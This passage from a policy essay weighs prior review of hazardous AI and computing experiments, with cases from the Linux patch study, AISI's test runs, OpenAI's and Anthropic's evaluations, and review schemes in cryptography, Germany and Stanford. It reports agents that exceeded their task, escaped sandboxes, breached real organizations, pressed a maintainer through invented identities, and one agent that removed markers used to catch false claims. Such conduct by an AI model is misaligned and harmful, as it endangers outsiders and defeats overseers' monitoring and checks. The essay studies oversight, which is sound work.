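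Some of what an agent does in Case D may also be speech, or at least resemble it. For example, an agent might post political arguments on a public forum as part of a persuasion study. Officials who objected to the posts because they might convince readers would be regulating the message. They could much more easily forbid the agent to guess passwords or flood the forum with traffic.

### When a rule about effects becomes a rule about ideas

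An experiment can be hazardous because of what happens while it runs, or because the knowledge it produces is dangerous in itself or can be misused. Favre and McKinnon drew this distinction in 1981, when biologists were learning to combine DNA from different organisms. The same study can pose both kinds of risk. An altered influenza virus might leak from a laboratory, and a published account of how to make it might help someone produce another.

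In a passage that Ram quotes, McDonald suggests distinguishing speech from conduct by asking whether the harm would occur even if the discoverer never told anyone about the work. If it would, a law against the experiment probably isn't a disguised restriction on speech. In Case D, the agent would damage other people's systems even if the work stayed secret. In Case C, the group might find that a simple change to ordinary training makes a model far better at breaking into computers. If the group kept quiet, others couldn't learn the method from it, so a law meant to prevent this discovery would be aimed at an idea.

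AI makes this test harder to apply because an experiment can produce a dangerous product as well as a finding. The improved model might be able to break into computers even if the group published nothing and had no idea how the model did it. In that respect, the model is more like a virus in a laboratory freezer than an article about the virus. Ram's reasoning would allow a rule requiring the group to secure the model, just as she would allow a rule that certain pathogen research take place only under containment. But a model, unlike a virus, is a file that can be sent electronically, and anyone who copies it has the dangerous product itself. A government could therefore describe a restriction on sharing weights as containment, while a critic could call it censorship, and both would be partly right.

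The wording of a rule often shows which hazard its drafters had in mind. The rule "No self-improvement experiment may run on a machine that can reach outside networks" is about effects, because a group can comply by disconnecting the machine and still investigate the same question. The rule "No one may run an experiment whose results could help others build a self-improving system" is about ideas, because no precaution inside the laboratory would satisfy it. Many actual rules would be less clear. A board told to consider "all risks of the research" could start with network access and end by discussing what a hostile government might do with the paper.

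A good check is to ask what safeguard would change the board's answer. If the board would approve the experiment with better isolation, its concern is the run or the product. If it would refuse even with perfect isolation and secure storage, it is objecting to the findings. This check is stricter than Ram's test, which can allow a complete ban where a precaution would be enough. It would also be harder for a hostile board to get around.

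In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to withhold details of experiments that had made bird flu spread more easily among ferrets. *Balancing scientific freedom and national security* (2012) reports that Georgetown professors John Kraemer and Lawrence Gostin argued that the request didn't violate the First Amendment, but that a fair, transparent process run by research organizations would be better than government constraints. Their first point is fairly easy to accept, because the government was only asking. The advisory board later reversed itself, and both journals published the work in full.

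Ram thinks a compulsory ban on such research would probably be unconstitutional if its purpose were to prevent misuse of the results. American courts rarely let the government silence one person to stop a crime that someone else might commit. She also doubts that such bans work, since one of the bird flu teams was in the Netherlands, beyond the reach of American law. That objection is weaker if the aim is to gain time. A year's delay could be valuable if it let software companies fix a flaw before attackers learned of it.

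She allows two exceptions. If the danger is so great that the government could lawfully stop publication, it may also stop the research. A ban might also survive if the knowledge could only do harm. Few findings about AI would fit this second exception, because people who defend computer systems usually need to know what attackers know. The first exception is more plausible, but the government would need specific evidence about the expected result, and researchers often run an experiment because nobody can predict what it will show.

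## What harm can a computational experiment do, and would review have prevented it?

The case for prior review doesn't depend on the claim that some knowledge is too dangerous to have. It can rest on the damage an experiment does to strangers while it runs, which even the broadest theories of a right to research let the government regulate. The argument has five premises:

1. Some computational experiments can seriously harm people outside the research team.
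2. Those people haven't consented to the risk.
3. The harm can happen before anyone publishes anything, and it can be irreversible.
4. The researcher gains from going ahead and doesn't bear the loss.
5. Liability can't undo the harm afterwards, and it may never reach a university team.

The argument's conclusion is that someone other than the researcher should approve these experiments before they begin. This follows only if a reviewer reading the plan would notice dangers the researcher had missed or ignored.

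### Do the premises hold?

Recent events support the claim that some experiments can do serious harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. But none of the incidents described here appears to have injured anyone. The claim that an experiment could kill people is still a forecast, though a reasonable one, inferred from what agents have attempted and from how many hospitals and utilities depend on the same software.

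Volunteers in human-subjects research can read a consent form and decline, but an AI agent on the open internet might affect anyone, so its operators can't know whom to ask. People who connect a computer to the internet haven't consented to attacks just because they expect them. Lack of consent alone doesn't justify review, because everyone imposes small risks on strangers, for instance by driving to work. It matters when the risk is serious and nobody who might be harmed has had a chance to refuse.

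Science's existing checks also come too late to prevent harm during a run, since peer reviewers see an experiment only when it is over. Some damage is easy to repair, as when a company deletes a fake account or restores a database from a backup. But nobody can undo the theft of medical records or recall a malicious program that strangers have already copied.

The premise about researchers' incentives is exaggerated, because a disaster can end a career. A better version of it is about judgment rather than greed. Someone who has spent months designing an experiment wants to believe that its precautions are adequate, and is badly placed to notice if they aren't.

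Liability encourages precautions, but it works best when the damage is moderate and it is clear who caused it. If an experiment wastes an hour of a thousand people's time, probably none of them will sue. If it disables a hospital network, the university may not have enough money to compensate everyone, and no payment would bring back a patient who died. Even when the damage is moderate, a victim has to find out who was responsible, which is hard if an AI agent acted through invented identities, and a state university may claim immunity. Criminal law adds little, because computer-crime statutes mostly punish people who break in on purpose, and the researchers may not have intended a break-in.

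A reviewer is more likely to notice a danger in the plan than one caused by a mistake in carrying it out. A risk is foreseeable in the design if the experiment would endanger outsiders even if everyone followed the plan exactly. A committee that reads the plan has a fair chance of spotting such a risk. In a misconfiguration, researchers set something up incorrectly, so the experiment they run isn't the one they planned. The committee can't spot that mistake because it happens after the review.

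### The Linux study

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tested whether an outsider could slip a security flaw into the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Anyone may propose a change to Linux, called a patch, and maintainers read each patch before accepting it. Wu and Lu found three minor bugs, wrote patches that appeared to fix them but introduced new flaws, and sent the patches under false names. Wu and Lu (2020) write in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they waited for a maintainer to reply that a patch looked good, then immediately pointed out the flaw and supplied a correct patch. They say none of the flawed patches got into any version of Linux.

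The University of Minnesota researchers didn't ask the Linux maintainers' permission. They explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that maintainers who knew about the study would have been on the lookout for bad patches. They also didn't apply to their IRB beforehand, because they thought they were studying a process and not people.

The IRB considered the study only after it was over. In November 2020 the researchers posted a summary on Twitter, and people objected. A leading computer security conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, had already accepted the paper, and its chairs asked the researchers to consult the IRB. The IRB decided that the study was not human-subjects research, so it had no jurisdiction. The conference kept the paper.

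In a statement the following May, IEEE S&P (2021) admitted that asking for an IRB decision so late had been a mistake. Its program committee also found that the IRB had received too little detail about the experiment. More detail might not have changed the IRB's answer, since the committee couldn't agree on whether the maintainers were human subjects. It was certain, however, that the study had violated the autonomy of "secondary stakeholders", people who are affected by research but aren't its direct subjects. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

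The harm to strangers was mainly lost time. Wu and Lu admitted wasting the maintainers' time, but the greater loss came in April 2021, when the same group submitted patches from an unrelated project and a senior maintainer took them for another trick. The Linux developers banned the whole university from contributing. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), the computer science department suspended the research that day and promised to investigate how the method had been approved. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that Linux's advisory board had to re-examine 435 contributions associated with the university. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers whom the board thanked for helping.

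The maintainers' own mistake caused some of this work. In *Re*, a message to other kernel developers, Machek (2021) pointed out that the 2021 patches involved no deception and asked whether the developers owed the university an apology too. But it was predictable that maintainers would become suspicious after being deceived, because their job is to decide whose code to trust.

A review committee that asked about harm to outsiders would very likely have caught the problem, because the plan was to deceive strangers who maintain critical software and offer them flawed code. IEEE S&P's program committee named a safer method, a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project, and thought it would have had equal or greater scientific value. A review committee could also have suggested telling one senior person in the Linux project, much as an employer's management approves sending staff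 fake phishing emails as a test.

There are two reasons for caution about this conclusion. First, four expert reviewers read the paper for the conference, and their ratings put it in the top 5 percent of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, and nobody followed it up. Their main job was to judge the science, but experts can evidently read about a hazard without stopping to consider it. Second, a committee depends on what researchers tell it. When the program committee checked the patches, it found the paper's description of them ambiguous and in some cases misleading.

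Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* reports that the Linux Foundation, which supports Linux's development, demanded that future IRB reviews of experiments on people normally ensure those people's consent. That wouldn't have helped here, because the IRB had decided that the experiment had no human subjects. A board for hazardous experiments would need to ask who could be harmed, whether or not they are subjects of the study.

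### AISI's 122 runs

Experiments with AI agents are harder to judge in advance, because the plan doesn't determine what the agent will do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures their hacking skills by having them attack simulated computer networks. In July 2026 it ran one such exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the agents' task. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

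Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 exceeded its task in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. This isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left instructions and accounts online, and later agents found and used them. AISI also can't say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people rather than a fictional test.

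Part of the trouble came from a faulty prompt, which in a number of runs led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its intended limits. A committee reading the plan would have seen the intended task but not the faulty prompt. Correcting the prompts wouldn't have prevented all of it, because agents also exceeded their limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The rest was visible in the design. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' misuse filters, and not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the runs. General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, about three days after the behavior began, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. Anyone reading the plan could have asked what would prevent a capable agent from approaching real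 people, and the only answer was the model's own training.

A committee is less certain to have asked. Evaluators commonly used these settings, and AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, a judgment it says it didn't revisit quickly enough as models improved. A committee of similar experts could easily have approved the plan for an earlier model and not looked at it again. If an approval doesn't lapse when researchers switch to a more capable model, it soon becomes weak evidence of the actual danger.

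A committee that asked only about isolation would also have missed the problem, because the agents reached strangers through the internet access that AISI had given them. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines, and AISI found that none of them tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems.

### When containment fails

During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in July, agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and went on to breach Hugging Face. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Both companies' experiments were probably less safe in practice than their plans suggested, and a committee that read only a description of the intended safeguards might well have approved them.

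A better committee would have asked for evidence that the isolation worked. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the July incident showed why the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone (a sandbox is a closed environment for running untrusted programs). OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously attack its containment to find gaps before an experiment exposes them. A committee could read the results of such tests before an experiment starts, which would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the testing models can miss gaps too.

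Monitoring can catch some of what advance checks miss. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test was generous because OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident and knew what had happened. A September case is more convincing. A configuration error, which a description of the planned run wouldn't have mentioned, let a model in training reach the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

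This kind of monitoring takes a lot of computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives an estimate of an extra 20 percent of the computing being monitored. The monitoring also requires people who are ready to act. If an alert indicates a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

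Tests of a model's behavior before release are also incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a model trained for long tasks that the company's existing evaluations had missed. Staff found them during limited internal use and paused access to the model. A committee that relied on the earlier test results would have had no warning of these failures. A small trial with a reliable way to stop it can reveal more than another month of reading documents.

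These incidents don't fit the argument for review well. A committee would have had the best chance of stopping the Linux study and AISI's exercise, whose most serious attempts failed, and a worse chance of stopping the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the agents broke into other organizations' systems.

### How close do university experiments come?

Few universities can afford to train the largest AI models, but their researchers can build agents on top of them. In 2025, for example, researchers at the University of British Columbia, the company Sakana AI and elsewhere introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The system picks a version of the agent from an archive, has it change its own code, tests the new version on programming problems, and adds it to the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the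 problems in a standard software repair test, up from 20 percent at the start. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and workflows.

The team reported that it ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits, had people oversee the process, and kept an archive recording which version each agent came from. In one trial meant to stop agents from falsely claiming that they had tested their code, an agent scored well by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims. Because the trial took place in a sandbox, this cheating affected only the team's own results.

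Hyperagents, a 2026 successor by an overlapping team, also lets the agent rewrite the procedure that produces its improvements. Like the earlier paper, it reports sandboxing and human oversight. Both projects resemble the self-improvement experiment on an isolated machine (case C) more than the one with access to live systems (case D). But the original agent relied on a commercial language model running on the model developer's servers, so its isolation couldn't be total. A reviewer would want to know what else the agent could reach.

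University agents are also less dangerous than AISI's when they use commercial models with the developers' filters switched on. Unlike an ordinary customer, AISI could have these filters removed because it is a trusted testing partner. But researchers can download open-weight models and run them without a developer's filters. The Darwin Gödel Machine's code is also public. It comes with a warning that it runs untrusted programs written by a model, but nothing forces others who run it to use a sandbox.

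The published self-improvement experiments therefore provide little evidence that academics often run hazardous computational experiments. They show that university teams can build agents whose behavior surprises them, and that each team chooses its own precautions. The Linux study shows that academics sometimes test live infrastructure when they think a simulation would be less convincing. Whether review would mostly slow down careful teams is a separate question.

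### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers, accepted the principle that a team should justify an experiment's safety before continuing it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

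*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes the initial guidelines, which cover alignment training (teaching a model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. Developers would check training data for tasks that reward cheating, have models attack the sandboxes to find gaps, and keep records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. A monitoring system would alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it did harm. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use inside or outside the company.

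A safety case puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to proceed. In *Freedman*, the Supreme Court put it on the censor, because Maryland was licensing films, which are speech. Requiring an operator to show that a dangerous machine is safe is much less controversial, and a training run whose agents might attack other companies is more like running such a machine than showing a film.

The proposal is less independent than an IRB, which has at least one outside member. In November, OpenAI reported that it now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. Its internal safety group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This is prior review, but the company still judges its own experiments, and outside parties such as Hugging Face have no vote. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently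 Aligned*, was unsure that the safety-case guidelines would be enough, but thought they would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them.

OpenAI's support for the idea carries some weight because the company has already accepted delays. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was still holding back its largest planned run. But after July the company also needed to restore its reputation, and it wrote the guidelines for training runs that few universities could afford.

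Universities could adopt some of the guidelines without the whole procedure. Several concern whether someone will notice a failure and be able to stop the run. Before an experiment begins, a committee can check that it has an alarm, a person on call and a working way to stop it, even if the committee can't predict what will go wrong.

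## What happened when prior review was extended to other research?

A committee that checked alarms and stopping procedures before an AI experiment would have a small, useful job. Critics of IRBs would expect that job to grow, because boards that began with medical experiments ended up reviewing interviews. But IRBs are only one form of prior review. Biologists have long needed approval for some work with recombinant DNA and dangerous pathogens, and other fields have tried prior review without copying the IRB. Three of these attempts are close enough to AI research to compare: an American scheme for checking cryptographers' papers, Germany's committees for research that others could misuse, and Stanford University's review of proposals for AI grants.

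### Cryptographers' papers

The National Security Agency (NSA) deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects those of the United States. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish powerful new encryption methods. The agency worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, notice weaknesses in the codes they already had, or learn how to attack American ones. A weakness in American codes could matter for decades, because the equipment was used for so long. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that some equipment still in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was working on machines meant to last until 2030. It also warns that restricting the research too much could itself damage national security, because businesses needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage.

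The first attempts at control were improvised. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineers' professional society IEEE to warn that papers at a coming symposium might break arms export law. A Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative, and the symposium went ahead. Even so, faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers to ensure legal backing from the universities. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) adds that Stanford's lawyers had told one student that the university might not cover the costs if the student were prosecuted.

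The Patent Office went further with George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, after his university applied for a patent on his encryption device. The office ordered him to keep the principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order included no reason, end date or way to appeal. Officials withdrew it in June 1978, after protests.

The NSA also wanted a say in funding. From 1977 the National Science Foundation sent it cryptography proposals for comment, but refused to accept objections without reasons. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, and the foundation funded both anyway. However, Adleman's grant required him to hold back any result that might need classification while officials examined it for up to 60 days. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated a different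 version. These two grants are hard to reconcile with Pierce's conclusion that the NSA had acquired control of the foundation's cryptography funding.

In 1980, at the request of the NSA's director, the American Council on Education convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. According to Pierce, the agency was considering a law that would have made it a crime to publish certain cryptographic work without a license. The group rejected compulsory review. Its members had no security clearances, so they couldn't tell how much secrecy was necessary, and they thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

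In 1981 the group recommended a trial. The NSA would consult the technical societies and then name the research areas it wanted to review. It would invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change or delay it proposed. An author who disagreed could take the matter to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors did not have to take part, and those who did could ignore the advice.

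Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent. He opposed any restraint. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would be the first step towards a compulsory one. He also expected the NSA to cite the group's report as evidence that the government needed to control cryptography.

In Wallerstein's account, the scheme imposed little burden. By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through it. The NSA saw a national security problem in two of them, and in both cases everyone involved was satisfied with the solution. Pierce, writing two years later, says the scheme had failed. He quotes James Bamford, who wrote in his 1982 book on the NSA that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it.

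These accounts are hard to reconcile. Cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 is a large share of the field's output. Bamford may have written too early, since the NSA didn't set out its procedures until April 1982. But the number of papers doesn't prove that the scheme changed anyone's behavior. MIT was already sending the NSA all its cryptography results when it sent them to other experts for comment, and some of the 46 papers may have reached the agency the same way.

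The scheme still met resistance. Pierce mentions a scientist who turned down a National Science Foundation grant because he feared NSA control, and an AAUP subcommittee protested the arrangement. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed such conflicts more broadly. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the review concluded that a policy of "security through secrecy" would chill science and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security.

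The NSA was unhappy for the opposite reason. It feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would go unreviewed because nobody had to use the system. Voluntary review does have this weakness, since whoever writes the most dangerous paper may be the least willing to submit it. Someone had evidently sent out a paper against the government's wishes by August 1989, when the New York Times ran the headline "Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections", as MDWiki's *George Davida* records.

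Davida's fear of compulsion only partly came true. The government did try to make Daniel Bernstein get a license for a paper, but it used export rules that predated the voluntary scheme, and it dropped the demand in 1995. It may have been cautious partly because Justice Department lawyers had concluded, in a nonbinding 1978 memorandum, that using those rules to restrain cryptographers' ideas was unconstitutional. Davida was more clearly right that basic research and working systems are hard to separate. When the courts considered whether source code is speech, they largely had to decide whether the two could be separated.

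Pierce also describes earlier attempts at voluntary censorship. During the First World War, US government departments asked reporters to censor themselves, but the information came out in publications that hadn't joined. In 1954, a new Commerce Department office asked businesses not to send unclassified strategic data abroad, and few took notice. The Office of Censorship, established in 1941, did much better. It issued a narrow code that identified the types of military information that could help the enemy, and compliance was generally good. Wartime patriotism surely helped, but the First World War scheme had that advantage too, so the short, specific list seems to have made a difference.

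Wallerstein warned against assuming that the cryptography scheme would work elsewhere. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. The NSA used cryptography itself, so its staff could understand the papers, and problem papers were rare. AI research has far more authors, although the number who run seriously hazardous experiments may still be small. The bigger difference is that the NSA reviewed manuscripts after the work was finished. Review at that stage would have come too late to help the Linux maintainers or the strangers whom AISI's agents approached.

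### Germany's advisory committees

In 2013, the AAUP found ethics review in Germany only for clinical trials. In 2014, the German Research Foundation (DFG), which funds much of the country's academic research, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, responded to the dispute over the bird flu experiments by recommending a new kind of committee to advise on "security-relevant" research. This is work that could produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. The research is "of concern" if the misuse could follow directly and the damage would be significant.

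The *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, DFG and Leopoldina's guide for committees on the ethics of security-relevant research, contains a model statute revised in December 2025. Under the statute, a committee has at least five members from different disciplines, all with research experience. One should be a lawyer, and one should come from ethics, philosophy or theology. Researchers are expected to apply before they start potentially security-relevant work. The chair checks each application first, normally within two weeks, and sends doubtful cases to the full committee, which should normally finish within another four weeks. The researchers may comment on the relevant facts and submit their own expert opinions. The committee can raise no objection, attach conditions, or recommend against the project. It must give reasons for conditions or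 a negative decision, and any member may attach a dissent.

A committee's decision doesn't bind the researcher, so a scholar who receives a negative opinion may still go ahead. This is the main way the committees fit with Article 5(3) of the Basic Law. The list of harms also fits the article, since DFG and Leopoldina describe the interests on it as constitutionally protected. The two organizations decline to set general ethical criteria or "red lines" and want committees to judge each case in its own circumstances. That leaves room for a scholar's reasons but makes decisions harder to predict.

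The model statute does put some pressure on researchers. A committee may open a case on its own initiative if it learns of a project that worries it, and members of the university must then answer its questions truthfully and give it access to relevant documents. The committee also sends its decision to the university's leadership, and a junior researcher might not feel free to ignore a negative opinion that the president has read.

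Outside pressure does more to make seeking the committees' advice a requirement. DFG and Leopoldina note that publishers and funders increasingly ask for committee opinions. *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) quotes funding calls from the federal research ministry that require applicants to involve their institution's committee, if it has one, before applying. The higher education laws of four German states (Brandenburg, Hesse, Lower Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein) explicitly require that research ethics committees be involved. None of this gives the committees a veto, but researchers who need the funding have to go through the procedure.

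Germany's committees have multiplied quickly but handled few cases. By September 2024 the country had at least 122 such committees or comparable bodies, serving more than 300 institutions. In four surveys they reported at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, about one per committee in eight years, and only nine outright negative opinions. The latest survey, covering 2022 and 2023, found at least 30 projects. The committees cleared at least seven of these without conditions and eleven with conditions, and advised against two entirely. Their reviews took between a week and three months.

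The true number of cases is certainly higher, since only 72 of the 142 people the organizers contacted took part in the latest survey. But the institutions that replied had 59 committees, and just 11 of these accounted for all 30 projects. A low caseload could mean that German academics seldom do dangerous work, or that they don't know whom to ask. On average, respondents rated their own committee's visibility at less than 50 percent.

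Some of the conditions were sensible and specific. In biology, committees recommended a higher level of laboratory containment than the state authority had required, or asked researchers to consult them again before publishing risky results on potential pandemic pathogens. Stricter containment protects people from the experiment, whatever its findings, while the second condition is a form of review before publication, much like the NSA's.

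The two outright refusals of 2022–23 were based instead on who the partners were, rather than on what the experiment could do to anyone. One committee advised against an energy project because it considered it an arms collaboration. In the other case, the Chinese partners were known to work with China's military. These may be good reasons to decline a partnership. Committees have also taken up export controls, data protection and whether projects respect a university's promise to do only civilian research. Twelve respondents said their committee had discussed international collaborations, and 16 committees had discussed export controls.

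The committees now deal with a wider range of issues, though they still handle few cases. Much of the pressure to widen their work came from outside. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and amid growing rivalry with China, German politicians have wanted universities to protect "research security", which includes preventing espionage and unwanted transfers of technology. DFG and Leopoldina concede that many committees lack the expertise to judge these questions. In their preface to the 2024 report, the presidents of the two organizations warned that the committees must not take on too many new tasks and should keep to judging how specific results and methods could be misused, at almost the same time as politicians were proposing to use the committees more.

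AI has hardly figured in this work. Two of the 30 projects were in computer science, and Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert's summaries of the decisions don't identify any as an AI case, though respondents didn't name the field for half the projects. The closest thing to an AI case was a simulated consultation, in which members of the joint committee that DFG and Leopoldina run to support the local committees tried out their list of questions on a published study and later papers by the same researchers. In the study, the researchers had used drug-discovery software to look for poisons instead of medicines, and within a few hours it had identified thousands of highly toxic molecules.

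That study suits the German procedure well, because the danger lies in what someone else might do with the results. The procedure is less suited to an agent that breaks into a hospital's network during a test, because nobody has misused anything. DFG and Leopoldina also mention dangers that arise from carrying out a project, and a committee could probably take such a case if a researcher brought it. But a computer scientist who read only the definition might not realize that she should bring it.

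AI projects in Germany are also reviewed outside these committees. ZEVEDI's *Zur forschungsethischen Begutachtung von KI Forschungsprojekten*, guidance from a center for responsible digitalization in the state of Hesse, describes ethics review as voluntary in principle. But it says that an ethics opinion is part of the methodological standard in typical cases and that funders or journals often require one.

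### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's IRB reviewed research on human subjects, so an AI project without any could win a grant without anyone asking whom it might harm. Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist (not the Bernstein of the encryption case), and his colleagues described their remedy in a 2021 article, *Ethics and Society Review*.

Researchers who apply to a participating grant program must complete the review before the program releases any money. They write a statement describing the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the world at large, and how they plan to reduce those risks. A panel of faculty from several disciplines reads the statement and may return it with comments, and the researchers and the panel then revise the plan together.

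In its first year the review covered 41 proposals to a large AI grant program at the university. In a survey afterwards, all the researchers who replied were willing to submit projects again, and 58 percent felt that the review had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the 58 percent figure runs from 37 to 77 percent. Willingness to submit again is also weak evidence of approval when researchers have to go through the review to get a grant. And the survey measured what researchers thought of the process, which may have little to do with whether it prevented harm.

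Still, these researchers were far more content than most of the scholars who write about IRBs. One likely reason is that the panel negotiated with them instead of just ruling on their plans. Another is that the stakes were lower, since a researcher who dislikes the panel's comments can look for money elsewhere and nobody will stop the project. The AAUP staff defended this kind of condition on funding in 2001, and even Hamburger finds it less troubling than a general system of permissions. The First Amendment is also unlikely to restrict how Stanford awards its own grants, because it is a private university.

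The main objection is that "harm to society" has no natural limit. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the inclusion of diverse stakeholders in the research, dual use (the potential of peaceful research for hostile purposes) and the representation of different groups in datasets. These are reasonable concerns for an AI researcher, but almost any project could affect a minority group somehow, and people disagree in good faith about which effects are harmful. Some would say that a study that makes welfare fraud easier to detect protects taxpayers, and others that it persecutes the poor. A panel that can withhold money might begin to favor researchers on one side without noticing. The IRBs that Ceci and his colleagues tested considered political impact even though the rules forbade it, whereas Stanford's panel is supposed to consider such effects.

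The panel's defenders could answer that it is meant to improve projects rather than choose between them, and that ignoring social effects is also a choice. That is a fair answer for a program that wants its grantees to reflect on their work. It is less convincing for a board that can forbid research, because the board would use the same broad question about social effects to decide who may work at all.

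The procedure isn't designed to catch hazardous runs, either. A team could write three thoughtful pages about bias and unemployment without mentioning that its agent will have open internet access. The panel reads the plan at the time of the grant, so its judgment can go out of date, as AISI's did. The most dangerous experiment on campus might not need a grant, in which case the panel wouldn't review it.

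### What went with restraint, and what with spread?

| | Cryptography papers | German committees | Stanford's AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off review | An author in a named research area chooses to send a manuscript | A researcher sees a risk of misuse, or a funder or state law requires advice | An application to a participating program |
| Who reviews | The NSA, with a committee of five for disputes | Academics from several disciplines | A faculty panel |
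| Force | None | None formally, but some funders insist on the procedure | No money until the process is complete |
| Known cases | About 46 papers by 1982 | At least 124 projects, 2016–2023 | 41 proposals in the first year |
| Spread | Never became compulsory; officials used separate export rules | Into military partners, export controls and foreign influence | One year is too short to tell |

The cryptography scheme stayed the narrowest because it covered only research areas that the NSA had to name in advance, and one agency ran it for one purpose. The German committees have a much broader definition of harm, and they are standing bodies with few cases. When politicians or university leaders needed someone to look at a Chinese partnership, a committee with "security" in its name already existed. IRBs may have taken on unfunded research partly because they, too, were already in place.

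Making review voluntary doesn't seem to be enough to keep it from becoming a requirement. The American and German schemes both left the final decision to the researcher, but only the German one had funders and publishers who came to want the result. Davida had worried that the government would make a voluntary scheme compulsory by law. In Germany, much of the pressure has instead come through grant conditions, which each funder can add independently. A university that wants its AI board to remain advisory would therefore have to consider who else will ask for the board's opinion.

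Low rates of objection are also an ambiguous sign of restraint. The NSA found a problem in two of 46 papers, or about 4 percent, and the German committees gave a negative opinion in about 7 percent of their known cases. These rates could reflect good judgment, a lack of dangerous work, or reviewers' lack of power to refuse. Reviewers who can only advise have less reason to fear blame than an IRB member whose approval lets a study begin, so they may approve studies more readily.

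The three cases can't establish which of these features mattered, because the schemes belong to different countries and decades and several features occurred together. The narrow scheme, for example, also had a tiny field and expert reviewers. Much of the evidence comes from people close to the schemes. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert work for the joint committee whose progress they report, and Stanford's evaluators designed the review they evaluated. None of the three schemes could stop a researcher with other funding from starting an experiment, so they don't show whether a board with a veto would stay small. IRBs have a veto, and their work did spread, but it is unclear from their history how much of the spread was due to the veto and how much to the breadth of the Common Rule.

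## Would review of AI experiments stop the wrong research?

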